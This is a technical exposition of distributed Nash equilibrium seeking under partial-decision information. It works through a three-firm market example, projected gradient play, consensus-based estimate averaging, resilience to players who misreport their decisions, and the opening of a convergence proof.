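# Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information: Projected-Gradient Dynamics and Their Convergence Proofs

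## Convex games, Nash equilibria and projected gradient play

Distributed Nash equilibrium seeking is a problem in game theory and control theory. Several players each make a decision, such as how much to produce or how fast to send data, and each wants to keep its own cost low, though that cost also depends on what the others decide. A Nash equilibrium is a joint decision from which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own part. The players must find an equilibrium through repeated small adjustments, although each knows only its own costs and hears about the others only from its neighbours on a communication network.

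Gradient methods for finding Nash equilibria predate the networked algorithms. In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, Rosen (1965) proved that a broad class of games with continuous decisions has an equilibrium, and gave a concavity condition under which it is unique. Rosen also gave differential equations in which players adjust their decisions along gradients, and proved that under the same condition the decisions converge to the equilibrium from any starting point. To follow these equations, players must know everyone's current decision at all times. Most networked algorithms keep the gradient dynamics but drop this requirement, and their convergence proofs reuse the inequalities from the full-information case.

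### The game, and three firms that play it

In a game with N players, player i chooses a vector xᵢ from its decision set Ωᵢ. The vector x = (x₁, …, x_N) stacks all the decisions, and x₋ᵢ denotes the decisions of every player except i. The joint set Ω is the product of the individual sets, so no player's choice restricts another's options. Player i's cost is Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

This is a convex game if every Ωᵢ is non-empty, closed and convex (the straight line between two allowed decisions stays inside the set) and every Jᵢ is convex in xᵢ for any fixed decisions of the others. The costs also have continuous derivatives. Economists usually maximise payoffs, which is why Rosen wrote of concave games; a change of sign turns one into the other. A joint decision x* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i,

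Jᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*) ≤ Jᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) for every yᵢ in Ωᵢ.

A small market makes this concrete. Three firms sell the same good, and firm i produces xᵢ ≥ 0. The price is 14 minus total output, the same demand line that Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*, uses for a two-firm example. Production costs firm i an amount kᵢxᵢ + ½xᵢ², with k = (2, 4, 6). Each firm minimises the negative of its profit, which works out as

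Jᵢ = (3/2)xᵢ² + xᵢ × (sum of the other two outputs) − bᵢxᵢ, with b = (12, 10, 8).

Each cost is convex in the firm's own output, which is all the definition requires. The product terms prevent it from being jointly convex in all three outputs.

The derivative of firm i's cost with respect to its own output is

Fᵢ(x) = 3xᵢ + (sum of the other two outputs) − bᵢ.

If all three firms produce something at the equilibrium, all three derivatives must be zero there. This means 2xᵢ + S = bᵢ for each firm, where S is total output. Adding the three equations gives 5S = 30, so S = 6 and x* = (3, 2, 1). The price is 8 and the profits are 13.5, 6 and 1.5.

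An equilibrium need not be good for the players as a group. At equilibrium these firms earn 21 in total, while a cartel producing (3.2, 1.2, 0) would earn 25.2. The cartel's outcome is not an equilibrium, because each firm could raise its own profit by producing more.

### Variational inequality and fixed point

The pseudo-gradient F(x) is the vector that stacks each player's gradient of its own cost with respect to its own decision. It differs from an ordinary gradient because each block comes from a different function.

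Setting F to zero found the equilibrium of the three firms, but that only works when the constraints play no part. Suppose b₃ were 4 instead of 8. The equations would then ask firm 3 for a negative output. The actual equilibrium is (3.25, 2.25, 0), where F = (0, 0, 1.5). Firm 3 would still like to move downwards and has no room. The variational inequality covers both situations: find x* in Ω such that

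⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in Ω,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. In the altered game the left side is 1.5 times x₃, which no allowed output can make negative.

Every equilibrium x* solves this inequality. Let yᵢ be any alternative action in Ωᵢ for player i. Because Ωᵢ is convex, it contains the line segment from xᵢ* to yᵢ. With the other players' actions fixed, player i's cost is nowhere lower on this segment than at xᵢ*, so its slope at xᵢ* in the direction of yᵢ is at least zero. That slope is the inner product of player i's gradient at x* with yᵢ − xᵢ*. Summing these inequalities over all players gives the variational inequality.

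Conversely, suppose x* solves the inequality, and let x differ from x* only in player i's part, yᵢ. The other terms vanish, so the inner product of player i's gradient with yᵢ − xᵢ* is non-negative. A convex function lies above its tangent, so Jᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) is at least Jᵢ(x*) plus that inner product, and player i cannot lower its cost by deviating. Only this second half requires the costs to be convex, as Sakos points out. Without convexity, an equilibrium still solves the inequality, but a solution might be, for example, a local maximum of some player's cost.

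The equivalence becomes an algorithm through the Euclidean projection. For any point z, proj(z) is the point of Ω nearest to z. A point p of Ω is the projection of z exactly when

⟨z − p, y − p⟩ ≤ 0 for every y in Ω,

since otherwise a small move from p towards y would bring it closer to z. Now put z = x* − αF(x*) and p = x*, with any α > 0. The condition reads −α⟨F(x*), y − x*⟩ ≤ 0, which is the variational inequality again. So x* is an equilibrium if and only if

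x* = proj(x* − αF(x*)).

The same points satisfy this equation whatever the choice of α, but that choice strongly affects whether an iteration converges to them. *Fully distributed Nash equilibrium seeking over time-varying communication networks* (Bianchi and Grammatico, 2020) takes both equivalences from Facchinei and Pang's 2003 textbook, *Finite-Dimensional Variational Inequalities and Complementarity Problems*, the standard reference in this literature. Sakos credits the first to a 1974 paper by Alain Bensoussan.

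### Monotonicity

Whether there is one equilibrium, and whether gradient steps find it, depends mostly on how F changes from point to point. Three conditions of increasing strength recur:

- F is monotone if ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 for all x and y in Ω.
- F is strictly monotone if that inner product is positive whenever x and y differ.
- F is strongly monotone with constant μ > 0 if the inner product is at least μ‖x − y‖².

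With a single player, F is the gradient of that player's cost, and the three conditions mean that the cost is convex, strictly convex or strongly convex, respectively. Papers that use payoffs instead of costs, such as *Second-Order Mirror Descent* (2021), reverse the inequalities.

If F is differentiable, we can test whether it is monotone using its Jacobian DF, the matrix of partial derivatives. With d = x − y, the inner product ⟨F(x) − F(y), d⟩ is the average of ⟨d, DF·d⟩ along the line segment from y to x. The antisymmetric part of DF adds nothing to ⟨d, DF·d⟩, so the test needs only the eigenvalues of the symmetric part, (DF + DFᵀ)/2. If none of these eigenvalues is negative anywhere in Ω, F is monotone. If they are all at least μ everywhere in Ω, F is strongly monotone with constant μ. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, quote this second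 result from Facchinei and Pang as an equivalence. If the eigenvalues are all positive everywhere in Ω, F is strictly monotone, but the converse does not hold. For example, F(x) = x³ is strictly monotone although its derivative at zero is zero.

For the three firms, the Jacobian is constant, with rows (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3). This is twice the identity plus a matrix of ones. It multiplies a change by 5 when all firms expand equally, in the direction (1, 1, 1), and by 2 when one firm expands and another contracts by the same amount, leaving total output unchanged. The eigenvalues are therefore 2, 2 and 5. The smallest gives μ = 2, and the largest gives the Lipschitz constant L = 5, the smallest number for which ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. The condition number κ = L/μ is 2.5.

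This game's Jacobian is symmetric, which the general theory does not require. *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (2020) recalls that a pseudo-gradient is the gradient of a single function exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric, and that finding an equilibrium then reduces to an ordinary minimisation. Such games are called potential games. For the firms, the function is (3/2)(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 12x₁ − 10x₂ − 8x₃. If firm 1 reacted more strongly to firm 2 than firm 2 did to firm 1, the Jacobian would no longer be symmetric, but F could still be strongly monotone.

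On a closed convex set, with F continuous, the three conditions settle the number of equilibria as follows.

| Condition on F | Equilibria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | None, one, or a convex set of them | F(x, y) = (x + y, x + y) on the square from −1 to 1: every point with x + y = 0 |
| Strictly monotone | At most one | F(x) = eˣ on the whole line: none |
| Strongly monotone | Exactly one | The three firms: (3, 2, 1) |

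A game with strictly monotone F has at most one Nash equilibrium. If x* and y* are both equilibria, the variational inequality gives ⟨F(x*), y* − x*⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨F(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≥ 0. Adding these gives ⟨F(x*) − F(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≤ 0. Strict monotonicity makes the left side positive whenever x* ≠ y*, so x* = y*.

A convex game with continuous costs has an equilibrium if every decision set is closed and bounded, even if F is not monotone. Sakos proves this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, following Gérard Debreu's 1952 paper. The theorem does not apply to the firms' sets, which have no upper limit, but strong monotonicity of F still guarantees an equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar cite this guarantee as their reason for preferring strong monotonicity to "diagonal strict concavity", a slightly weaker condition that Rosen used on bounded sets.

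### Why gradient play converges when everyone sees everything

Turn the fixed-point equation into an update rule and the result is projected gradient play:

x(k+1) = proj(x(k) − αF(x(k))).

All players update simultaneously. Each takes a step of size α against its own gradient, then projects the result onto its own decision set. Because Ω is the product of these sets, the joint projection splits into N separate ones, and no player needs to know another's constraints. However, a player's gradient can depend on the other players' decisions. For example, Firm 1 needs to know the other two outputs to compute 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 12. The setting in which every player sees the current decisions of all others is called full-decision information.

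Suppose F is strongly monotone with constant μ and Lipschitz with constant L. To prove convergence, we compare the result of one update with the equilibrium, which is a fixed point of the update.

1. Projection never increases the distance between two points. Let p and q be the projections of u and v. The condition for p, tested with q, and the condition for q, tested with p, add up to ‖p − q‖² ≤ ⟨u − v, p − q⟩. The right side is at most ‖u − v‖‖p − q‖, so ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖.
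2. Apply this to the updates of x(k) and x*. Write e for x(k) − x* and g for F(x(k)) − F(x*). Then ‖x(k+1) − x*‖² ≤ ‖e − αg‖² = ‖e‖² − 2α⟨g, e⟩ + α²‖g‖².
3. Strong monotonicity makes ⟨g, e⟩ at least μ‖e‖². The Lipschitz condition makes ‖g‖² at most L²‖e‖².

Together these give

‖x(k+1) − x*‖² ≤ (1 − 2αμ + α²L²) ‖x(k) − x*‖².

The factor is below one exactly when 0 < α < 2μ/L². The distance to the equilibrium then shrinks at least geometrically, which this literature calls linear convergence. Sakos (2025), in *Learning with Variational Inequalities*, gives essentially this argument and traces it to a 1960 report by E. H. Zarantonello. Sakos's statement includes the endpoints of the interval, but the factor equals one there, so the argument proves convergence only when the inequalities are strict.

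The proof uses the fact that x* is an equilibrium only to show that the update leaves it fixed. The same steps show that the update shrinks the distance between any two points by at least the same factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the update therefore has exactly one fixed point on any non-empty closed convex set. This is why, for Lipschitz F, strong monotonicity guarantees a unique equilibrium even when the set is unbounded.

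The term 2αμ is the gain from moving in roughly the right direction, and α²L² is the loss from overshooting. The best tradeoff is α = μ/L², which *Geometric Convergence of Gradient Play Algorithms for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2018) lists as the optimal step size for this method. With this step size, each iteration multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 1/κ². For a condition number of κ = 100, this bound guarantees that the distance falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) after about 20,000 iterations.

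For the firms the rule allows any α below 4/25 = 0.16. Take α = 0.1, for which the guaranteed factor is 0.85, and let all three start from zero output:

| Step | Outputs | Squared distance to (3, 2, 1) | Guaranteed upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | (1.20, 1.00, 0.80) | 4.28 | 11.90 |
| 2 | (1.86, 1.50, 1.14) | 1.57 | 10.12 |
| 5 | (2.61, 1.94, 1.27) | 0.23 | 6.21 |
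| 10 | (2.89, 2.00, 1.11) | 0.02 | 2.76 |
| 20 | (2.99, 2.00, 1.01) | 0.0003 | 0.54 |

Firm 3 passes its equilibrium output by the second step, because its rivals have not yet filled the market, and then comes back down.

The guarantee is loose here because the Jacobian is symmetric. The error splits into components along the eigenvectors, and each step multiplies them by 1 − 2α and 1 − 5α. Any positive α below 0.4 therefore gives convergence, and that limit is two and a half times the one from the proof. With α = 2/7, each step reduces the distance to the equilibrium to at most 3/7 of its previous value.

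### Why monotonicity alone is not enough

With μ = 0 the factor in the proof becomes 1 + α²L², which is larger than one for every step size. That could have been a weakness of the proof. It is a weakness of the method, as a game with two players shows. The first chooses a number x and pays xy; the second chooses y and pays −xy. Both may choose any real number. The pseudo-gradient is

F(x, y) = (y, −x),

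and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). The Jacobian is purely antisymmetric, so ⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ is zero for every pair of points z and w. F is monotone, though not strictly. At every point F is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so a gradient step makes no progress towards it.

One simultaneous step takes (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx). The new squared distance from the origin is

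(x − αy)² + (y + αx)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²).

Each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by the square root of 1 + α². With α = 0.1 the distance doubles after about 140 steps, and a smaller α only slows the drift. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) derives the same factor and also considers players who take turns, in which case the iterates stay bounded but still do not converge to the equilibrium. In continuous time the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. *On the exact convergence to Nash equilibrium in hypomonotone regimes* (2021) describes this cycling for a game that is monotone but not strictly monotone, with its equilibrium at the origin, while the same dynamics converge under strict monotonicity.

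Shrinking the steps over time, the usual remedy for overshooting, also fails. Belgioioso, Fabiani and colleagues (2018), in *On the convergence of discrete-time linear systems*, ran this game from the point (1/2, 0) with steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and saw persistent oscillations. The growth factors now have a finite product, so the distance from the equilibrium levels off at about 0.96, almost double its starting value. But the angles through which the point turns add up like the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the point keeps circling. Belgioioso and colleagues prove that the method fails in this way for a class of two-player zero-sum games and for every sequence of steps that tends to zero but has an infinite sum. Bounded decision sets would stop the distance from growing without limit, but they would not make the method converge, because near an interior equilibrium the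 projection does nothing and every step still leads outwards.

Gradient play converges for small enough steps if each player's own cost has a little curvature, for example if we add (μ/2)x² to the first cost and (μ/2)y² to the second. Sakos makes the same change to rock-paper-scissors in the companion notes. The pseudo-gradient becomes (μx + y, μy − x), which is strongly monotone with constant μ and has L² = 1 + μ². Each step now multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by exactly 1 − 2αμ + α²L², so the proof's bound is tight for this game, and play fails to converge for any α of 2μ/L² or more. No larger step limit can therefore be guaranteed from μ and L alone, even though this limit was cautious for the three firms. With μ = 0.1 the limit is about 0.198.

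Strong monotonicity is the standard assumption for plain projected gradient play with a fixed step, although other update rules reach an equilibrium in merely monotone games.

### What the firms cannot see

So far we have assumed that firm 1 knows x₂ and x₃ at every step. Bianchi and Grammatico observe that this full-decision information requires a coordinator who broadcasts the data to the whole network, which is impractical in some applications. Their example is a market like this one, where a firm's profit depends on total sales, which no firm can observe directly.

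In this example, a firm that knew the demand line and could read the market price could work out total output, since the price is 14 minus that total. The partial-information assumption is more natural while firms are still settling their production plans and there is no price to read. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (Salehisadaghiani, Shi and Pavel, 2017) lists engineering cases where the assumption is easier to justify: radios that share a spectrum, vehicles that can communicate only with nearby vehicles, and peer-to-peer networks with no central node.

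Under partial-decision information, each player knows its own cost function and decision set but learns about others' decisions only through messages from its neighbours in a communication network. The network is a graph with one node per player and a link between any two players that can exchange messages. In the basic version, the links work in both directions and the graph is connected, meaning that a chain of links leads from any player to any other. This graph need not match the pattern of who affects whose cost. For example, all three firms affect one another through the price, even if two of them have no link between them.

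The players compete in their decisions but cooperate in exchanging messages. Salehisadaghiani and colleagues argue that players have a reason to exchange information because each of them lacks data it needs. This gives a firm a reason to listen, but no reason to report its own output truthfully, and it might well gain by exaggerating its output to make the others produce less. The theory assumes that players do not act strategically when they exchange information. This is reasonable for devices that run a prescribed network protocol, but it is a strong assumption for competing firms.

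Suppose the three firms sit on a line, with firm 2 in the middle, so that firms 1 and 3 never exchange messages. If each ignored the other's output, firm 1 would use the gradient 3x₁ + x₂ − 12 and firm 3 would use x₂ + 3x₃ − 8. With suitable step sizes, gradient play would still converge, but to about (3.52, 1.43, 2.19), where firm 3 makes more than twice its equilibrium output. To reach (3, 2, 1), firm 1 needs at least a good estimate of x₃, which it can get only through firm 2.

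## How players act on estimates of one another's decisions

Because each player cannot see all the others' decisions, it keeps an estimate of each one and corrects these estimates by averaging them with its neighbours' estimates. Player i's estimate vector zᵢ has entries zᵢⱼ, its current estimate of player j's decision, and zᵢᵢ, its own decision xᵢ. The three firms together store nine numbers instead of three.

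### The basic algorithm

The averaging weights form the mixing matrix W, whose entry wᵢⱼ is the weight that player i gives to player j's estimate vector. The weights are nonnegative, and wᵢⱼ is zero unless j is i or a neighbour of i. Every row sums to one, so W is row-stochastic. If every column also sums to one, W is doubly stochastic.

In the version that Bianchi and Grammatico analyse, each player i does three things in every round k:

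1. It averages the estimate vectors it holds and receives: ẑᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(k).
2. It takes a projected gradient step in its own decision, starting from the averaged vector: xᵢ(k+1) = projᵢ(ẑᵢᵢ − α∇ᵢJᵢ(ẑᵢ)).
3. It keeps the averaged guesses for everyone else: zᵢⱼ(k+1) = ẑᵢⱼ for j ≠ i.

∇ᵢJᵢ is the gradient of player i's cost with respect to its own decision, and projᵢ is the projection onto Ωᵢ. Player i can compute both under partial-decision information.

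To write all players' updates as one equation, stack the estimate vectors into a single long vector z. The extended pseudo-gradient **F**(z) is the pseudo-gradient with each player's part evaluated at that player's own estimate vector, so its ith block is ∇ᵢJᵢ(zᵢ). If all players hold the same vector x, then **F**(z) = F(x). Let R be the matrix that picks the actual decisions out of z. Its transpose Rᵀ puts each player's gradient into the slot for that player's own decision and zeros everywhere else. The algorithm is then

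z(k+1) = proj(Wz(k) − αRᵀ**F**(Wz(k))).

In this formula, W averages whole estimate vectors, while the projection acts only on the players' own decisions. Estimates of other players' decisions are unconstrained, so a firm may temporarily estimate a rival's output to be negative.

### Choosing the weights

If links work in both directions, players can build a doubly stochastic W without any central planning. Let dᵢ be the number of player i's neighbours. The Metropolis weights are

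wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)) for neighbours i and j,

and each player gives the remaining weight to itself. The formula treats i and j alike, so W is symmetric and its columns sum to one because its rows do. No neighbour of player i gets more than 1/(1 + dᵢ), which leaves at least that much for player i's own vector. Players only have to tell each other how many neighbours they have. Bianchi and Grammatico point out that they can repeat this in every round if the links change.

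On the path 1–2–3, firm 2 has two neighbours and the others have one each. Both links get weight 1/3, and W has rows (2/3, 1/3, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/3, 2/3). Under a simpler rule, each firm would weight itself and its neighbours equally, and the rows would be (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). The middle column would sum to 4/3, so firm 2's guesses would count for more than the others'.

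The column sums of W determine whether mixing changes the mean of the players' estimates. If W is doubly stochastic, mixing brings their estimates of x₁ closer together without changing the mean, so only the gradient steps move it. Double stochasticity is harder to obtain when links are one-way.

### Two rounds for the three firms

Let the firms start from zero in every entry, with α = 0.1. In the first round, averaging changes nothing, and the gradients are −12, −10 and −8. The firms move to outputs of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, exactly as they would with full information. No firm has yet heard of anyone else's move. The second round goes as follows:

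| Firm | Estimate vector after round 1 | Averaged vector in round 2 | Own gradient there | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.20, 0, 0) | (0.80, 0.33, 0) | −9.27 | 1.73 |
| 2 | (0, 1.00, 0) | (0.40, 0.33, 0.27) | −8.33 | 1.17 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.80) | (0, 0.33, 0.53) | −6.07 | 1.14 |

With full information, the second step led to (1.86, 1.50, 1.14). Firm 2 now lags furthest behind because it gives two thirds of the weight to neighbours who still believed that it produced nothing, which pulls its own entry down from 1.00 to 0.33 before the gradient step. Firms average their own entries, even though they know them exactly, because mixing would otherwise no longer preserve the mean guess.

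Firm 1 still estimates firm 3's output as zero, because firm 2 had no information about firm 3 to pass on until this round. In round three, firm 1's estimate of x₃ rises to 0.09, when firm 3's output is already 1.14. Estimates always lag behind decisions while the decisions are changing, and the lag is longer on a larger network.

The mean guess also moves slowly: with N players, each gradient step moves it by only 1/N of the step. In round two, firm 1's gradient step raises its own entry by 0.93 but leaves the other two guesses about x₁ unchanged, so the mean of the three rises by 0.31.

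### Averaging before the gradient step or beside it

An earlier algorithm by Tatiana Tatarenko and Angelia Nedić, for games without constraints, evaluates the gradient at each player's old estimate vector and adds the step to the new average:

z(k+1) = Wz(k) − αRᵀ**F**(z(k)).

Averaging and gradient computation run in parallel here, so a player can compute its gradient while it waits for messages, but new information reaches the gradient one round later. In round two, firm 1 would compute its gradient at (1.2, 0, 0), as if the other firms still produced nothing. The outputs would be about (1.64, 1.03, 1.09).

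Both orders need one exchange of messages per round, but their known convergence guarantees differ greatly. Bianchi and Grammatico compared the two on a market with 20 firms, after removing the limits on output. Their theorem allowed a step size of 0.002 when averaging came first. The existing theorem for the side-by-side version allowed only 0.000004, and at that setting it was far slower. But the side-by-side version also converged when they ran it at 0.002, although no theorem covered it at that step size. At least in this example, the 500-fold difference therefore comes from the proofs and is little evidence of which order is better in practice.

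### Every resting point is an equilibrium

Suppose the network is strongly connected, meaning that messages can travel from every player to every other along some chain of links. If the algorithm reaches a state that another round leaves unchanged, then all players' estimates agree and their decisions form a Nash equilibrium.

To prove this, fix a player j and look at everyone's guesses about j's decision. If decisions are vectors, take one coordinate at a time. At a resting point, step 3 of the algorithm gives

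zᵢⱼ = Σₗ wᵢₗ zₗⱼ for every i ≠ j.

So every player except j holds a guess that is a weighted average of its own guess and its neighbours' guesses. Let m be the largest value of zᵢⱼ over all players i, and suppose some player i ≠ j holds it. An average of numbers no larger than m can equal m only if every number with positive weight equals m, so all the players that i listens to also hold m. Repeating this argument along a chain of players that leads back to j gives xⱼ = m. The same argument with the smallest value shows that xⱼ is also the minimum, so all guesses about j equal j's true decision.

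This holds for every j, so all estimate vectors equal the true joint decision x, and so do their averages. Step 2 of the algorithm then reads

xᵢ = projᵢ(xᵢ − α∇ᵢJᵢ(x)) for every i,

which is the fixed-point equation for a Nash equilibrium in a convex game. Conversely, if all players hold an equilibrium x* as their estimate vector, neither averaging nor the gradient step moves them.

The argument requires the rows of W to sum to one, but it requires no condition on the columns, no monotonicity of F and no limit on α. It also covers the side-by-side order, since the guesses obey the same equation. Gadjov and Pavel (2021) prove a closely related lemma in *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting*, showing that if the network is strongly connected and each player minimises its cost subject to agreeing with its neighbours, the players are at the equilibrium. Connectivity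 is essential because, if the link between firms 2 and 3 failed permanently, firms 1 and 2 could agree on any value for x₃, and nothing would correct a wrong one.

### Why the full-information proof no longer works

Knowing where the algorithm can stop does not prove that it converges to such a point. The projection inequality and the Lipschitz condition used in the full-information proof still hold for estimate vectors, but strong monotonicity does not.

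The players' dynamics now use the map Rᵀ**F**, which acts on all N estimate vectors together. This map is monotone only if, for every pair of states, the change in each player's gradient times the change in that player's own decision, summed over players, is non-negative. Suppose two states differ only in firm 1's estimate vector, with its own output higher by 1 and its estimate of firm 2's output lower by 4 in the second state. Firm 1's gradient then changes by 3 − 4 = −1, and the product with the change in its output is −1. The other firms contribute zero, so the sum is negative and Rᵀ**F** is not monotone, although F is strongly monotone with μ = 2.

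If firm 2's actual output fell by 4 while firm 1's rose by 1, firm 2's gradient would change by 1 − 12 = −11. That would add (−11) × (−4) = 44 to the sum and make the total 43. This term disappears when only firm 1's guess changes. The same problem arises in any game with linear gradients in which a player's gradient depends on someone else's decision, because a large enough error in the guess always outweighs the player's own curvature.

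The failure can lead a player away from equilibrium. Suppose all firms are at the equilibrium (3, 2, 1), except that firm 1 produces 3.5 and believes that firm 2 has shut down. Firm 1's gradient at this estimate vector is 10.5 + 0 + 1 − 12 = −0.5, so a gradient step would raise its output further above 3.

Bianchi (2023), in *Equilibrium seeking in games under partial-decision information*, calls this loss the major technical difficulty of the setting. Salehisadaghiani and colleagues contrast the setting with distributed optimisation, in which agents cooperate to minimise the sum of their costs. Each agent can then evaluate its cost at its own copy of the decision and adjust the whole copy, so the combined gradient stays monotone if the costs are convex. In a game, a player's gradient step adjusts only its own decision, and its guesses about the others change only through averaging. A convergence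 proof must therefore show that averaging corrects wrong guesses fast enough to outweigh the errors they cause in the gradient steps.

### Where the method came from

The combination of averaging with gradient steps came from distributed optimisation. *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs* (Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag, 2016) applied it to games in which each player's cost depends on its own decision and the sum of all decisions, as in the three-firm market. A player in such a game can estimate only the total instead of every other player's decision, which saves memory. An earlier version dates from 2012, and Bianchi calls the work seminal for the partial-information setting.

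Koshal and colleagues gave a synchronous algorithm, in which all players update together, and a gossip algorithm. In the gossip algorithm, each player has its own clock that ticks at random times, so the players don't need a common clock. When a player's clock ticks, it contacts one randomly chosen neighbour. The two average their estimates and each takes a gradient step, while the other players do nothing.

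Salehisadaghiani and Pavel (2016), in *Distributed Nash equilibrium seeking*, extended gossip to general convex games, where players need full estimate vectors rather than just the total. Their players leave their own decisions out of the averaging. If firm 1 with (1.2, 0, 0) met firm 2 with (0, 1, 0), their vectors would become (1.2, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 1, 0), and they would then take their gradient steps. This seems more natural than averaging one's own decision, but the weights that describe the exchange are no longer doubly stochastic. The proof handles this by introducing an auxiliary variable in which the two players average every entry.

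These early algorithms use diminishing steps. In Salehisadaghiani and Pavel's version, a player's nth update has step size 1/n. The sum of these steps is infinite, so decisions can move any distance, but the sum of their squares is finite. As the steps shrink, decisions change more slowly and the players' guesses about them become accurate. Under strict monotonicity and with bounded decision sets, the decisions converge to the equilibrium with probability one, but shrinking steps usually make convergence slow.

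For constant step sizes, Salehisadaghiani and Pavel assumed strong monotonicity and proved only an upper bound on the expected squared distance from the equilibrium x*. They expected play to keep fluctuating, but once all players' estimates equal x*, no exchange changes them, whichever pair meets and whatever the step size. The error remaining in the bound comes from the proof, which limits the size of each gradient step by a constant even close to the equilibrium. Later work proved exact convergence with constant step sizes.

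Two follow-up papers by the same pair adapt gossip to other networks. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking By Gossip in Games on Graphs* (2016) lets players skip estimating decisions that do not affect their own costs, and *Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Non-doubly Stochastic Communication Weight Matrix* allows one-way links.

Ye and Hu (2016), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking by A Consensus Based Approach*, derived a similar scheme in continuous time from leader-following consensus, a control-theory protocol by which networked agents track a leader's signal. Every player is the leader for its own decision and a follower for all the others. Estimates change faster than decisions, so each player's estimates stay close to the others' actual decisions. If decisions change slowly enough, play stays close to full-information gradient play, and Ye and Hu use this to prove convergence.

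### Why a firm might lie

Gadjov and Pavel object that all these methods rely on truthful reports, although a selfish player may gain by lying.

In the three-firm market, a firm can gain a lot by misreporting its output. Suppose firm 1 accurately passes on what it hears about the others but always reports its own output as 5. By the averaging argument above, firms 2 and 3 come to believe this and settle on outputs of 1.5 and 0.5. Firm 1's best actual output is then 3.33, and its profit rises from 13.5 to 16.7, while firms 2 and 3 both earn less than at the equilibrium. If firm 1 claimed an output of 10, both rivals would shut down, and it could earn the monopoly profit of 24 by producing 4.

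The rivals might notice that something is wrong, because when firm 1 claims to produce 5, the reports imply a price of 7, but the market price is 8.67. Gadjov and Pavel observe that such a mismatch shows that some player is lying, but generally not which one. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2025) constructs algorithms with stability guarantees for a player who deceives others in a different setting, where players learn from their payoffs without knowing the cost functions.

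Gadjov and Pavel accept that devices running a prescribed protocol have no opportunity to lie, and they also find truthfulness reasonable when players share a common goal or follow a central authority. But they note that even in these cases, broken transmitters, jamming and outside attackers can produce false data.

They responded with an algorithm that tolerates some false messages, whose journal version is *An Algorithm for Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting* (2023). It assumes that each player can observe some decisions directly, as a drone can measure the positions of nearby drones. For every other decision, a player compares its neighbours' reports with its own estimate. The player discards up to D of the highest reports above that estimate and up to D of the lowest below it, averages the rest, and then takes the usual gradient step.

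Suppose at most D of a player's neighbours are liars, and the player keeps one false report that is above its own guess. It must then have discarded D reports at least as high. At most D − 1 of these came from liars, so at least one was truthful. The false report therefore lies between the player's own guess and a truthful report, and averaging it in has the same effect as giving those two honest values more weight. Liars can slow agreement, but they cannot move guesses outside the range of honest ones.

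Under these conditions and a few others, Gadjov and Pavel prove convergence to the true equilibrium for strongly monotone games without constraints. Every truthful player needs at least 2D + 1 neighbours, and information about each player must still reach everyone after the discarding. Tolerating one liar therefore requires three neighbours per truthful player, so the method cannot help in a market with three firms, where each has at most two. Yuan, Yuan and Xia (2025), in *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Graphic Game Subject to Stochastic Deception Attacks*, instead use estimators that resist outliers, with an application to spacecraft.

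Gadjov and Pavel also assume that liars follow the gradient rule when they choose their real decisions, though a selfish player might not. If firm 1 ignored its gradient and held its actual output at 3.75, its rivals would cut back to about 1.81 and 0.81, and firm 1 would earn 14.06 instead of 13.5 without sending any false reports. *On the Role of Stubbornness in Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Franci, Fabiani and Zino, 2026) studies a related problem, in which stubborn agents affect the data that circulate on the network.

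## Proving convergence by tracking agreement and disagreement together

The players' estimates can be wrong in two ways. They may differ from one another, and their mean may differ from the equilibrium. Averaging reduces the disagreement but leaves the mean unchanged. Gradient steps move the mean towards the equilibrium but create new disagreement, because each player changes only the entry for its own action. Bianchi and Grammatico proved that, for a small enough step size, one round of averaging followed by a gradient step always reduces the combined error.

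The theorem covers convex games in which F is strongly monotone with constant μ and Lipschitz with constant L. Both conditions must hold on the whole space, because the mean of the players' guesses can lie outside Ω. The mixing matrix W must be doubly stochastic with a mixing factor σ below one.

### Splitting the error

Let z̄ be the mean of the N estimate vectors. Write z∥ for the state in which every player holds z̄, and z⊥ = z − z∥ for what remains. The first part lies in the consensus subspace, the set of states in which all players hold the same estimate vector. The second part sums to zero over the players, so it is at right angles to every state in that subspace. If z* is the state in which everyone holds the equilibrium x*, Pythagoras' theorem gives

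‖z − z*‖² = p² + q², where p = ‖z∥ − z*‖ and q = ‖z⊥‖.

The number p measures how far the mean is from the equilibrium, and q measures the disagreement. Since z∥ − z* consists of N copies of z̄ − x*, p equals √N‖z̄ − x*‖, and every N in the proof comes from this factor of √N.

The rows of W sum to one, so averaging leaves z∥ unchanged. The columns also sum to one, so the disagreement still sums to zero after averaging. Averaging therefore keeps p the same and reduces q to at most σq, where σ is the second largest singular value of W.

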